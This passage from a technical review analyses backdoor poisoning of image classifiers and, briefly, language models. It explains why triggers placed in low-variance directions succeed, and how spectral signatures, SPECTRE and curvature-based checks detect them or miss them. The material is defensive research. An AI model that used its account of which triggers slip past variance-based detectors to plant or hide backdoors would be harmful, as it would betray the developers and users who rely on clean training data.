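Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They computed the within-class covariance matrix of the pixel values and picked 20 of its 3,072 eigenvectors, spaced roughly evenly by the logarithm of their variance. They used each eigenvector in turn as the trigger, with φ = 0.05 and a trigger strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. For each trigger, they trained the network 25 times, on different splits of the data into about 9,600 training and 2,400 test images.

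The attack worked best in the low-variance directions. Flynn and colleagues show this in a graph but do not list the success rates. The design suits the question because the trigger's direction changes while its length, the poisoning fraction and the network stay the same. The triggers are also faint, at least when the eigenvector extends over the whole picture.

The directions can also differ in how much they overlap with the class signal. Flynn and colleagues' theory for linear models assumes that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to that signal, but eigenvectors of C need not be. If airplane pictures differ from automobile pictures mainly in broad areas of brightness, such as the sky, much of the class signal lies in high-variance directions. A trigger in one of those directions would push images towards one of the classes even without poisoning, and which class depends on the eigenvector's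 arbitrary sign.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of four image attacks, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adds little evidence. As the previous section explained, their scaling inflates the changes in low-variance dimensions. They also measure variance in the poisoned images rather than the clean ones, and they treat each dimension separately, so they miss low-variance directions that combine several correlated dimensions.

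Their experiment with faint corner patches allows a rough comparison between an unused and a used part of the image, because the corner is dark in MNIST digits but varies in CIFAR-10 photographs. At a brightness of 3 out of 255, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91% on MNIST. At 10 the rates were 80% and 97%, and at 30 both were 99%. The low-variance explanation predicts the higher success on MNIST with the two fainter patches, which occurred even though the MNIST patch had only four pixels and the CIFAR-10 patch had nine. The comparison is rough because the patch replaces the original pixels, so the size of the change to a photograph depends on what was there before, and because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn.

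### How quickly gradient descent learns a direction

The least-squares formulas describe a model at the minimum of its loss. Developers train deep networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, and often stop before the loss reaches a minimum. For a linear model, we can calculate how stopping early affects a backdoor.

Suppose training minimizes the average squared loss, starting from zero weights, and v is an eigenvector of C at right angles to the class mean μ. Write t for the number of steps times the step size. If the steps are small, the trigger alignment changes at the rate

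dh_v/dt = φαr − (s_v² + φα²)h_v.

Here r is the label of a poisoned input minus the average score that such an input would get without its trigger. The first term is the push from the poisoned examples. The second is the resistance to it, in which s_v² comes from the ordinary variation of the images and φα² from the poison itself. As the model learns the class signal, r rises from 1 towards 2. If we treat it as constant, the solution is

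h_v(t) = φαr/(s_v² + φα²) · (1 − e^(−(s_v² + φα²)t)).

Gradient descent therefore approaches the final weight at a rate of s_v² + φα². In a low-variance direction, the final weight is larger, but gradient descent takes longer to reach it. At the start of training, h_v is about φαrt whatever the variance, so no direction has an advantage yet.

The table gives the weights for the flat cigar, with variances of 4 and 0.04, φ = 5%, a trigger of length 1 and r = 1. The last column gives the ratio for a model trained to the end with a ridge penalty of 1/t on the average loss.

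| Training time t | Weight on long axis | Weight on thin axis | Ratio | Ratio with ridge penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 27 | 22 |
| unlimited | 0.012 | 0.56 | 45 | 45 |

So stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty. It can shrink the thin axis's advantage almost to nothing, but it can't reverse that advantage when the triggers have equal length. This is because h_v(t) is φαr times the integral of e^(−(s_v² + φα²)u) from u = 0 to t, and a smaller variance s_v² makes the integrand larger for every u > 0.

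If the triggers instead have equal length in standard deviations, early stopping favours the high-variance directions, as the ridge penalty did. For a trigger of k standard deviations, the effect on the score is

αh_v = φk²r/(1 + φk²) · (1 − e^(−s_v²(1 + φk²)t)),

and at any finite t this grows with s_v².

If a linear model is a good guide, neither the weight penalty nor early stopping had a strong effect in Flynn and colleagues' experiment. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a weight penalty of 0.0005. Their step sizes, including momentum, which lets successive steps build on each other, add up to a t of roughly 900, so early stopping acts like an additional penalty of about 0.001. Both values are small compared with φα², which was 0.0125. In a linear model, the advantage would level off in directions where the variance is much smaller than φα², because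 most of the resistance in those directions comes from the poison itself.

### Deep networks as linear models

A deep network isn't linear in its inputs, but it is nearly linear in its weights when they change only a little. For an input x, let ψ(x) be the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. Small changes in the weights change the output by approximately the inner product of those changes with ψ(x). The neural tangent kernel for two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(x′). In the limit of infinitely wide layers, training with squared loss is equivalent to least squares with ψ(x) as the input.

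Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, derive the effect of a single poisoned example in this setting, without a ridge penalty. If x_p is the poisoned input, r is its residual under the clean model and x_a is a triggered test input, the score of x_a changes by

r · ψ(x_p)ᵀQψ(x_a) / ψ(x_p)ᵀQψ(x_p).

The matrix Q removes everything in the span of the clean examples' feature vectors, so only directions in feature space that the clean training data leave unused can contribute. The formula with Q is the limit of the leverage formula as the penalty λ goes to zero. A positive penalty makes the cut-off gradual. It replaces Q with a matrix that multiplies the component in each direction by λ/(S + λ), where S is the clean data's sum of squares in that direction, and it adds λ to the formula's denominator.

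The kernel account implies an advantage for low-variance directions in the space of features, not pixels. Clean data leave most directions in that space unused. The network that Hayase and Oh attacked has about 10 million weights, but they trained it on only about 8,000 clean images, whose feature vectors span at most that many dimensions. Having a component in an unused direction therefore does little to set one trigger apart from another. The trigger must also change the features of different images in a similar way outside the clean span, because only then does the effect of one poisoned image carry over to others. Hayase and Oh do not relate this similarity to pixel variance, and their experiments with two triggers, a faint pattern of stripes and a 3-by-3 checkered patch, do not test whether the two are related.

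They also conclude that poisoned images work better when they are closer to clean ones. This is consistent with the low-variance claim, because the advantage comes from making the training trigger weaker than the test trigger, whichever unused direction the attacker picks. In the formula, if the training trigger's component outside the clean span points the same way as the test trigger's but is a tenth as long, the score of the triggered test input moves by 10r.

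Hayase and Oh tested the approach by using the kernel to design poisoned pictures of trucks and deer from CIFAR-10. With ten designed images, the striped trigger succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 21% for ten ordinary poisoned images. An ordinary attack needed about 100 images to reach 79%. However, the kernel only roughly models the real network. One designed image achieved 85% success in the kernel model but only 11% in the network.

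Hayase and Oh also attacked a model with a Laplace kernel, in which the influence of a training point fades with distance. Ten poisoned images had a success rate of only 11%, even on the triggered images used to design them, while a single poisoned image reached 100% with the neural tangent kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. They attribute the difference to the greater influence that distant points have under the neural tangent kernel. In this respect their deep network is more like least squares, where a point's leverage increases with distance, than like kernel smoothing.

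### Networks that learn their features

The kernel account keeps the features fixed, but real networks change them during training. Seddik and Seddik study the smallest model in which this can happen, a single neuron of the form

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The direction u is the feature. If u stays at a random starting value in a high-dimensional space, it hardly responds to the trigger, and the neuron behaves almost like a linear classifier. To model a feature that adapts, Seddik and Seddik set u proportional to C⁻¹v. Among all features with the same variance on clean data, this one responds most strongly to the trigger. They assume this choice rather than derive it, but when they trained u by gradient descent, its response to the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

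A backdoor needs a weaker trigger when the feature adapts. For small poisoning fractions φ, the required trigger strength is proportional to φ^(−1/2) in the linear model and to φ^(−1/4) with the adapted feature. An attacker who uses 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong with the adapted feature. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, networks that learned their features also needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features at every poisoning fraction.

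Low-variance directions keep their advantage when the feature adapts. If the trigger doesn't overlap with the class signal after whitening, both versions of the model depend on the trigger only through its length in standard deviations, so the required strength along an eigenvector is proportional to s_v in both. The proof covers one neuron, Gaussian data and unlimited training examples. It also assumes no penalty and no early stopping, the two things that weaken the effect in linear models.

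Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow the training of a two-layer network that applies the same filters to every patch of an image. In their model, one patch contains one of K equally common features, which shows the class, and the others contain noise. The trigger replaces one of the noise patches. Each feature appears in a share 1/K of the images and the trigger in a share φ, so the two compete for the network's weights. The network learns the trigger first if

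(trigger length / feature length)³ is much larger than 1/(φK).

The third power appears because a longer trigger produces a larger initial response from the random weights as well as larger updates. With φ = 1% and K = 10, the right-hand side is 10, so the trigger has to be well over twice as long as a feature. With 1,000 features instead of 10, it is 0.1, and a trigger about as long as a feature could be enough.

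This result does not imply that low-variance directions are better, because the noise in Li and Liu's model has the same variance in every direction. It doesn't contradict the claim either. Their theorem requires each patch to have very many dimensions, so the noise in any single direction is tiny. For example, if the strongest noise patch has a length of about 5 and one million dimensions, the standard deviation in each direction is 0.005, and a trigger of length 1 is 200 standard deviations long. Li and Liu also assume that the trigger is orthogonal to all the features, which leaves the attacker only low-variance directions.

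Their experiments are more informative about training time. With a BadNets patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five epochs. The linear formula explains how this can happen even in a direction where clean data vary little, since a strong trigger speeds up learning in its own direction through φα². At φ = 5%, the BadNets patch from the previous section, which has length 2.84, gives a φα² of 0.4, about 32 times the value for Flynn and colleagues' faint triggers. Early stopping would therefore do little against strong patches.

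On MNIST, the number of poisoned images mattered more than their fraction of the training set. Li and Liu varied both the size of the training set and the poisoning fraction φ. With 4,000 to 10,000 training images, the smallest attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time used 160 to 200 poisoned images. The time until the success rate stayed above 95% also fell as φ rose, halving between φ = 2% and φ = 10% with 10,000 training images.

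### Variance or spatial frequency?

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so broad patches of light and dark vary a lot from picture to picture, while fine stripes and checks vary little. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the eigenvectors of C are approximately waves, each with its own spatial frequency (the number of times it repeats across the image). The low-variance triggers in Flynn and colleagues' experiment were therefore probably mostly fine-grained patterns. A convolutional network might be especially sensitive to such patterns whatever their variance, because each of its filters covers a few neighbouring pixels.

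Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) tested the effect of frequency directly in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*. They split images into waves with the discrete cosine transform and used a fixed pattern of random noise as the trigger. An intensity of 0.06 was enough for a high success rate in the high frequencies, but the attack needed an intensity of 0.8 in the low frequencies and still worked less well.

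Intensity here is the size of the change to each wave, not the Euclidean length of the trigger. At equal intensity, the high-frequency trigger is longer because there are more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones. In a related experiment, Rao and colleagues placed the cut-off at one third of the frequency range in each dimension, which gives 441 high-frequency and 121 low-frequency waves for a 32-by-32 image. If the same cut-off applied here, the high-frequency trigger would be about 1.9 times as long at equal intensity. The 13-fold gap in intensity would then be a sevenfold gap in length, which is still large.

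Rao and colleagues attribute the gap to overlap with the class signal. They argue that people label images mostly by their low-frequency content, so a low-frequency trigger has to compete with what the network has learned about the classes. But they also mention that low frequencies dominate most images, which amounts to the variance explanation. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

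In another test, they kept only the highest-frequency quarter of the change that a BadNets patch makes to an image. The attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 100% on MNIST and 99.9% on a dataset of faces. This fits the earlier calculation for mixed triggers, in which a small low-variance part of a patch can produce most of its effect. But the full patch also succeeded almost every time, so the test does not measure how much the filtering weakened the attack.

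Logistic regression on raw pixels helps to separate the effect of variance from that of frequency. Shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image doesn't change its predictions, so they don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Flynn and colleagues report that poisoning also worked best in low-variance directions for logistic regression on CIFAR-10. Variance can therefore produce the pattern without any special sensitivity to frequency. In ResNet-18, both variance and frequency could still contribute.

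The order in which networks learn doesn't settle the question either. Rao and colleagues cite earlier reports that networks fit the low-frequency content of images before the high-frequency content. A linear model trained by gradient descent on photographs does the same, because it learns high-variance directions faster and low frequencies vary most in photographs.

A clearer test would add fine-grained noise to all the clean images until they varied more at high frequencies than at low ones. The best triggers should then move to lower frequencies if their effectiveness depends on variance, but stay at high frequencies if it depends on the network's sensitivity to fine patterns. None of the studies discussed here reports such a test.

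### Pixels or learned features

The theory uses a covariance matrix, and a deep network has several, one for the pixels and one for the features at each layer. An invertible linear layer acts like the change of units discussed earlier, so it doesn't change a trigger's length in standard deviations. Without a penalty or early stopping, the ranking of directions is therefore the same whether we use the covariance before or after the layer. If a linear layer discards information, the length can shrink but not grow. For example, a layer that blurs the image would completely remove a fine striped trigger, even if that trigger was the best choice under the pixel covariance.

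This matters most if the features are fixed before poisoning, as when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network trained elsewhere. The feature covariance then determines which triggers work. If the whole network trains on the poisoned data, it can learn new features that respond to the trigger, like the neuron in Seddik and Seddik. For Gaussian data, the pixel covariance then limits how well any feature could separate triggered from clean images.

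Early stopping and penalties make the scale of the features matter again, because gradient descent learns faster from a change that the network amplifies. An experiment by Hayase and Oh suggests that the features that matter are those from ordinary training. They designed their ten poisoned images with three different kernels. The kernel of a network trained on clean data gave the 72% success rate, while the kernel of the same network at its random initial weights gave 11% and that of an infinitely wide network gave 23%. However, changing the kernel changed the poisoned images but not the direction of the test trigger.

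Measuring the variance inside the poisoned network would be misleading, because the backdoor changes that variance. Li and Liu collected the internal features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images after training. Most of the poisoned images lay along the direction in which these features varied most, on the opposite side from clean images of the target class. So even if a trigger starts in a low-variance direction, training can move its effect into a high-variance one.

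### Rare strings in language models

A string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text looks like an unused direction. Consider a linear model of text with one input per string, which is 1 if a document contains the string and 0 otherwise. In least squares, m otherwise empty poisoned documents with residual r give the trigger string a weight of

mr/(m + λ),

where λ is again on the scale of a sum over documents. The number of clean documents does not appear. Now suppose the trigger is a common word that occurs in 1% of a million clean documents, independently of everything else the model uses. The clean sum of squares is then 10,000, and the attacker needs about 10,000 poisoned documents to get half of the full effect. If the corpus grows tenfold, so does this number.

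The first case resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor hardly depends on the size of the corpus. But this is only an analogy, because language models break text into pieces, and even a very rare string can consist of pieces that are common elsewhere. The network then combines these pieces in many nonlinear steps, and nobody has shown that the result behaves like an unused direction. The one-point theorems for ReLU networks don't support the analogy, since the poisoned length they require still grows with the number of clean examples. Even in the linear model, the number of poisoned documents stays constant only if λ does not grow with the corpus.

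Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with Souly and colleagues' result, but for a trigger of fixed strength it does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. Their formulas require φα² to reach a certain value in the linear model, and φα⁴ with the adapted feature. If the trigger strength α stays the same, the poisoned fraction φ must too, so the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the corpus. To offset a fortyfold drop in φ, the trigger would have to be 6.3 times as strong in the linear model and 2.5 times as strong with the adapted feature. The formulas assume some clean variance in every direction, and the required strength goes to zero as the clean variance along the trigger does. A trigger in a direction that clean data don't use would therefore remove the problem, but the explanation would then depend on the unproved part of the analogy.

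Comparing trigger strings of different rarity could test the analogy. As the corpus grows, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay about the same for a string absent from the clean text, but rise roughly in proportion to the corpus for a common phrase.

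## Does a low-variance direction hide poison or expose it?

Whether a low-variance direction hides or exposes poison depends on what the defender computes. A defender who looks along the directions where the data vary most will probably overlook a trigger in a low-variance direction. If the defender first rescales the data by the clean variance, the same trigger can be easy to find. The theorems on how well backdoors work do not establish how detectable they are, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis.

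### The same trigger before and after whitening

Suppose that a share φ of the inputs a defender examines carries the trigger αv. Along v, the clean inputs then average 0, the poisoned ones average α, and the mean of the mixture is φα. The gap between the two groups adds

(1 − φ)(φα)² + φ((1 − φ)α)² = φ(1 − φ)α²

to the variance along v.

In the flat cigar, with variances of 4 and 0.04, a trigger of length 1 along the thin axis with φ = 0.05 raises the variance there by 0.0475, from 0.04 to 0.0875. The long axis, at 4, is still the direction of greatest variance. After whitening by the clean covariance, the long axis has a variance of 1 and the thin axis has 0.0875/0.04, or about 2.2, so the thin axis becomes the direction of greatest variance.

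Suppose the defender removes the 7.5% of points that lie furthest from the mean along the direction of greatest variance. Without whitening, that direction is the long axis, where clean and poisoned points have the same distribution, so the rule removes only 7.5% of the poison. After whitening, the same rule removes over 99% of the poison if the data are Gaussian.

The attacker's gain and the defender's evidence are closely linked. By the earlier least-squares formula without a penalty, a trigger at right angles to the class signal raises a score by

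r·q/(1 + q), with q = φα²/s_v²,

where r is the poisoned residual and the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger. The variance after whitening rises by (1 − φ)q, so it too depends on the direction only through q. To match the thin-axis trigger of length 1, a trigger on the long axis needs a length of 10. It would raise the raw variance there from 4 to 8.75, which a defender could hardly miss. After whitening, both triggers give a variance of 2.2. For the same effect, then, low variance protects the attacker from a raw check and makes no difference to a whitened one.

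This example includes only the trigger, but in the usual attack the poisoned inputs also come from another class. In the two-class model with means μ and −μ, their mean differs from that of the clean inputs with the same label by αv − 2μ. The −2μ term comes from the false label, so a defender may detect the poisoned inputs even when the trigger αv is faint.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced a defence that uses the raw variance of a network's internal features instead of the pixels. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the features of all images with a given label. Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean along the direction of greatest variance. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network.

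Their main lemma gives a condition under which this works. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that their means are a distance D apart. If

D² ≥ 6σ²/φ,

some cut-off along the top direction leaves less than a share φ of the clean points beyond it and less than a share φ of the poisoned points within it. The σ² in this condition is the largest variance, wherever the trigger points. In the cigar it is 4, and D has to be about 22. After whitening by the clean covariance, σ² is 1, and D has to be about 11 standard deviations, or a length of 2.2 along the thin axis. The lemma is cautious because it holds for any distribution with these variances. For Gaussian data, a length of 1 was already enough.

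Tran and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with the target label. In their main results, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time before the defence. After they removed the images it flagged and retrained the network, the success rates were within one percentage point of those of a cleanly trained network. The defence missed the most poisoned images, 57 of 250, in the run where the network had learned the backdoor least well. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase the clean variance, the defence still removed all but a few of the poisoned images.

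The same method did not work when applied directly to the pixels. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of images, and argue that training amplifies the trigger in the features because the trigger predicts the label well. This agrees with Li and Liu's finding that most poisoned images ended up along the direction in which the features varied most.

### SPECTRE

The amplification is not always strong enough for the defence to work. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the defence against a one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, it reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed, from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the defence removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. They report that the direction separating poisoned from clean features often has low variance, as in the cigar example.

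Their own defence, SPECTRE, first whitens the features. It keeps the k directions of greatest variance, estimates the clean mean and covariance with a method designed to tolerate outliers, and uses those estimates to rescale the features.

SPECTRE adapts its scoring formula from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). The formula gives more weight to directions where the whitened variance is well above 1. In the cigar example, with SPECTRE's settings, the thin axis gets e⁴ (about 55) times as much weight as the long one. The formula can give extra weight to several directions at once, which helps if the poisoned images do not all differ from the clean ones in the same way.

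Whitening by the ordinary covariance of the poisoned data would be less useful. It makes the variance 1 in every direction, including the trigger's, so no direction stands out. Individual poisoned points may still look unusual, but less so. In the example, their center lies 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.75 under the clean covariance. However long the trigger, this distance can't exceed √((1 − φ)/φ), or 4.4 for φ = 5%, because the poison inflates the standard deviation too. (The limit on the leverage of identical points has the same cause.)

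Hayase and colleagues tested the effect of whitening by leaving it out while keeping the scoring rule the same. The table gives the number of poisoned images removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
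| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

This is good evidence that the poison was in the data and that the raw variance hid it. In the attacks with changed labels, retraining after SPECTRE brought the attack success rate to 0.4% or less.

Later tests are less favourable to SPECTRE. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it separated poisoned from clean samples on one image dataset but was at most 50% accurate on another. Wang, Hayase and colleagues studied models that train continuously on data from many contributors in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022). Every filter they tried let a little poison through in each round. When 3% of contributors were malicious, the attack success rate eventually approached 100% with every filter, though most slowly with SPECTRE.

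Recent papers still often use the unwhitened method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) scores samples along the top direction of the raw features, on the reasoning that a trigger creates a dominant outlier direction in them, but this doesn't happen in the cigar example. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes SPECTRE as the stronger variant but builds its medical-image detector on the original method. *CatBack* (2025) reports that spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases on tabular data and did worse at lower poisoning fractions.

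For models of program code, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) warns that the signal may not lie along a single direction. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) found that using more than one direction can improve detection. Low variance could explain some of these failures, but so could a signal spread over several directions. None of these papers reports how much clean data vary along the trigger direction.

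### Estimating a small variance from poisoned data

Whitening divides by the clean variances, so it needs accurate estimates of the small ones. If the defender estimates the clean variance along the thin axis as 0.08 instead of 0.04, the poisoned variance of 0.0875 looks almost normal. The same 0.04 error on the long axis would matter little.

Small variances are hard to estimate even without poison. Hayase and colleagues' experiments use 4,096-dimensional features and 5,000 clean images per label. If the data were Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction, random matrix theory shows that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance would still range from about 0.01 to 3.6. With 60 dimensions, they would range from about 0.8 to 1.2.

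Poison adds to the problem, because the defender does not know which points to leave out. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives the best possible accuracy for data with Gaussian-like tails. Up to a constant, the relative error in the variance of the worst direction is

φ·log(1/φ) + √(d/n),

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of points. At φ = 5%, the first term is 0.15, and more data will not reduce it. The second is 0.9 for 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 points, and 0.11 for 60 dimensions. Without some assumption about the clean distribution, no method works at all.

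Methods that run in reasonable time also need more data than this formula suggests. The guarantee behind SPECTRE's estimator requires about d²/φ² points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At φ = 5%, that is nearly 7 billion points for 4,096 dimensions and 1.4 million for 60. SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-10 are therefore empirical, since the sample is too small for its theorem to apply. The theorem also assumes that the clean data are Gaussian.

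Reducing the number of dimensions makes the estimate more reliable, but SPECTRE keeps the directions of greatest variance, so it can discard the one that reveals the poison. Hayase and colleagues had to keep at least 85 directions against one weak attack, but at most 55 against another attack, because the clean features in the remaining directions had heavy tails that upset the estimate. When the number of directions was fixed at 20 or 100, SPECTRE removed almost none of the poison in its worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore choose the number separately for each dataset to maximize the average outlier score. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case.

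So SPECTRE can find poison in directions of moderately low variance, but not in those with the very lowest. In the extreme case of an unused direction, all the variance comes from the poison. A defender with clean data would notice it at once, but one with only the poisoned data would see just another direction with a variance of 0.0475.

### How large a shift can a variance check miss?

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, gives a limit that depends on direction. Poison along v moves the mean of the data by φα and adds about φα² to the variance. If a defender can only notice when the variance roughly doubles, φα² can be as large as s_v². The trigger can then be up to s_v/√φ long, and the mean can move by up to

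s_v√φ.

For φ = 5%, this is 0.045 on the thin axis and 0.45 on the long one. High-variance directions therefore hide larger shifts.

More data doesn't remove this limit if the defender knows nothing about the clean data except their variance. A clean distribution may have a share φ of its points at a distance of s_v/√φ, which alone would give a variance of about s_v². Nobody can tell from the data whether such a group is poison or a genuine minority, like the few children in Koh and Liang's hospital data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, state the general result that if the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, no method can guarantee an error in estimating the mean below the order of σ√φ. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) presents an efficient algorithm that reaches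 this limit, apart from a sampling error of order σ√(d/n).

Knowing more about the shape of the data lowers the unavoidable error. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of order σφ√log(1/φ) for data with Gaussian-like tails and σφ for Gaussian data. At φ = 5%, ignoring constants, these limits are about 0.09σ and 0.05σ, compared with 0.22σ without that knowledge. All three limits use the same bound σ for every direction, but Diakonikolas and Kane note that the same algorithms typically also keep the error small when measured in standard deviations. The error allowed in each direction then shrinks with s_v.

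A larger hidden shift does not make a stronger backdoor, because at the limit of the variance check φα² equals s_v² in either direction. This makes q equal to 1, so the trigger raises a score by half the residual.

### Looking at the model instead of the data

A defender can also examine how sharply the trained model responds to its inputs. Granziol and Flynn compare the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and with respect to the inputs. In linear regression, the weight curvature is the raw covariance of the inputs, up to scale, and they argue that a small amount of faint poison produces no outlier in it. The input curvature is θθᵀ, so its value along v is h_v², the square of the trigger alignment.

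This second measure makes a low-variance trigger more visible. In the earlier comparison, a trigger of length 1 on the thin axis had the same effect on scores as a trigger of length 10 on the long axis. The short trigger therefore requires a weight ten times as large, which makes the curvature 100 times as large. For logistic regression on MNIST, Granziol and Flynn found that poisoning hardly changed the largest curvature with respect to the weights but substantially raised the largest curvature with respect to the inputs. They did not compare trigger directions.

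Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which serves as a model of very wide networks. Suppose that m poisoned examples with the label +1 sit at nearly the same point, and that a triggered test input lies at distance δ from them. With a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, the poison raises the test input's score by

E = e^(−δ²/(2ℓ²)) · m/(nλ + m),

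where n is the size of the training set and λ is the penalty on the average loss. The curvature at the test input rises by

δ²E²/ℓ⁴.

While m is small, the effect therefore grows in proportion to m and the curvature in proportion to m². At low poisoning fractions, the backdoor can work before the curvature rises noticeably above its normal level. If the test input is also very close to the poison, the curvature almost vanishes. For ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, an effect of 1 adds a curvature of only 0.01. A linear model has no such regime, because its curvature stays in fixed proportion to E².

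Granziol concludes that such attacks are provably undetectable by spectral methods, but the proof covers only the curvature at the triggered input, not the variance of the data or the features. It also omits one of the two terms in that curvature, the difference between score and label multiplied by the second derivative of the score. At the top of a bump in the score, this term is not small unless the score nearly equals the label. And if the score is high near the poison and low at clean inputs, it must rise somewhere in between, so a defender who looked there would find a steep slope.

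In Granziol's experiments with a 110-layer image network, as φ increased, the attack began to succeed before the top eigenvector of the input curvature resembled the trigger. In some runs with more poison, the second or third eigenvector resembled the trigger instead, so a defender who checked only the first would have missed the trigger.

Granziol also measured distances in the network's last hidden layer for CIFAR-10 at φ = 1%. Images from the other nine classes lay on average 5.1 to 6.2 from the clean mean of the target class without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 with it. The target class itself had a spread of 2.2, so the raw variance at this layer would reveal little. Tran and colleagues had their best results with a slightly earlier layer.

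The trade-off in Granziol's title is between robustness and fit. Granziol adds a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and proves for kernel regression that a larger penalty always reduces the model's capacity to fit its training data. In a linear model, the penalty is equivalent to a stronger ridge penalty. With φ = 2% and augmented training images, raising the penalty tenfold lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 7% and clean accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long with the higher penalty raised accuracy to 79%, but it also raised the attack success rate to 71%. This was almost no better than using a smaller penalty for the original training time, which gave 79% accuracy and a 72% success rate.

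## Why can low variance protect against attacks on overall accuracy?

An indiscriminate attacker succeeds only if ordinary test inputs end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the inputs of each class lie close together and far from the boundary, a small shift of the boundary misclassifies few of them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that linear classifiers resist poisoning best when the classes are far apart and vary little. This is consistent with the claim about backdoors because the two results concern different directions and different goals.

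### Two classes on a line

Suya and colleagues start with inputs that are single numbers. Half of the clean inputs have the label −1 and come from a Gaussian distribution with mean γ₁ and standard deviation σ. The other half have the label +1 and come from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a larger mean, γ₂. The classifier's score is wx + b, where the weight w can only be +1 or −1, and training minimizes the hinge loss. The attacker adds ε poisoned points for every clean one, so the poisoned fraction of the training data is φ = ε/(1 + ε). Each poisoned point can have either label, but its input must lie between −u and u.

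The attacker needs to place poison at only two points in this range, u with the label −1 and −u with the label +1. When b changes, the hinge loss of any single point changes at a rate of −1, 0 or +1, however far away the point is. The poison's total contribution to the derivative of the loss with respect to b therefore lies between −ε and ε, and some mixture of the two points produces every value in that range. Among all poison that leads to the same b, these two points also give a classifier with w = +1 the largest loss, while a classifier with w = −1 can fit them perfectly, so they are also the best choice for reversing the weight.

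Theorem 5.3 gives the highest error that the attacker can cause. If the poison can reverse the weight, the error becomes Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/(2σ)), which is one minus the clean error. Otherwise, the attacker puts all the poison on one of the two points and moves the boundary by some distance s. With D for half the distance between the means, the error is then

½Φ((s − D)/σ) + ½Φ(−(s + D)/σ).

### Moving the boundary

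Suppose the class means are −1 and +1, and the attacker moves the boundary from 0 to 0.2. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned points per clean point the attacker needs for this shift, provided the weight does not reverse.

| Standard deviation | Clean error | Error after the move | Increase (percentage points) | Poison needed (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.19% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
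| 0.58 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 16.3% | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.1 | 0.04 |

At a standard deviation of 0.3, the attacker needs three times as much poison as at 1 and adds less than a third as many errors. But the increase in errors peaks at a standard deviation near 0.58 and then falls, because in very wide classes the move corrects nearly as many inputs as it newly misclassifies.

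The ranking also depends on whether we measure the absolute or relative increase in error. The relative increase is larger for the tighter classes, whose error more than quadruples, while the error at a standard deviation of 1 rises by only 3%. Suya and colleagues use the absolute increase but note that the relative increase might matter more in security-critical applications.

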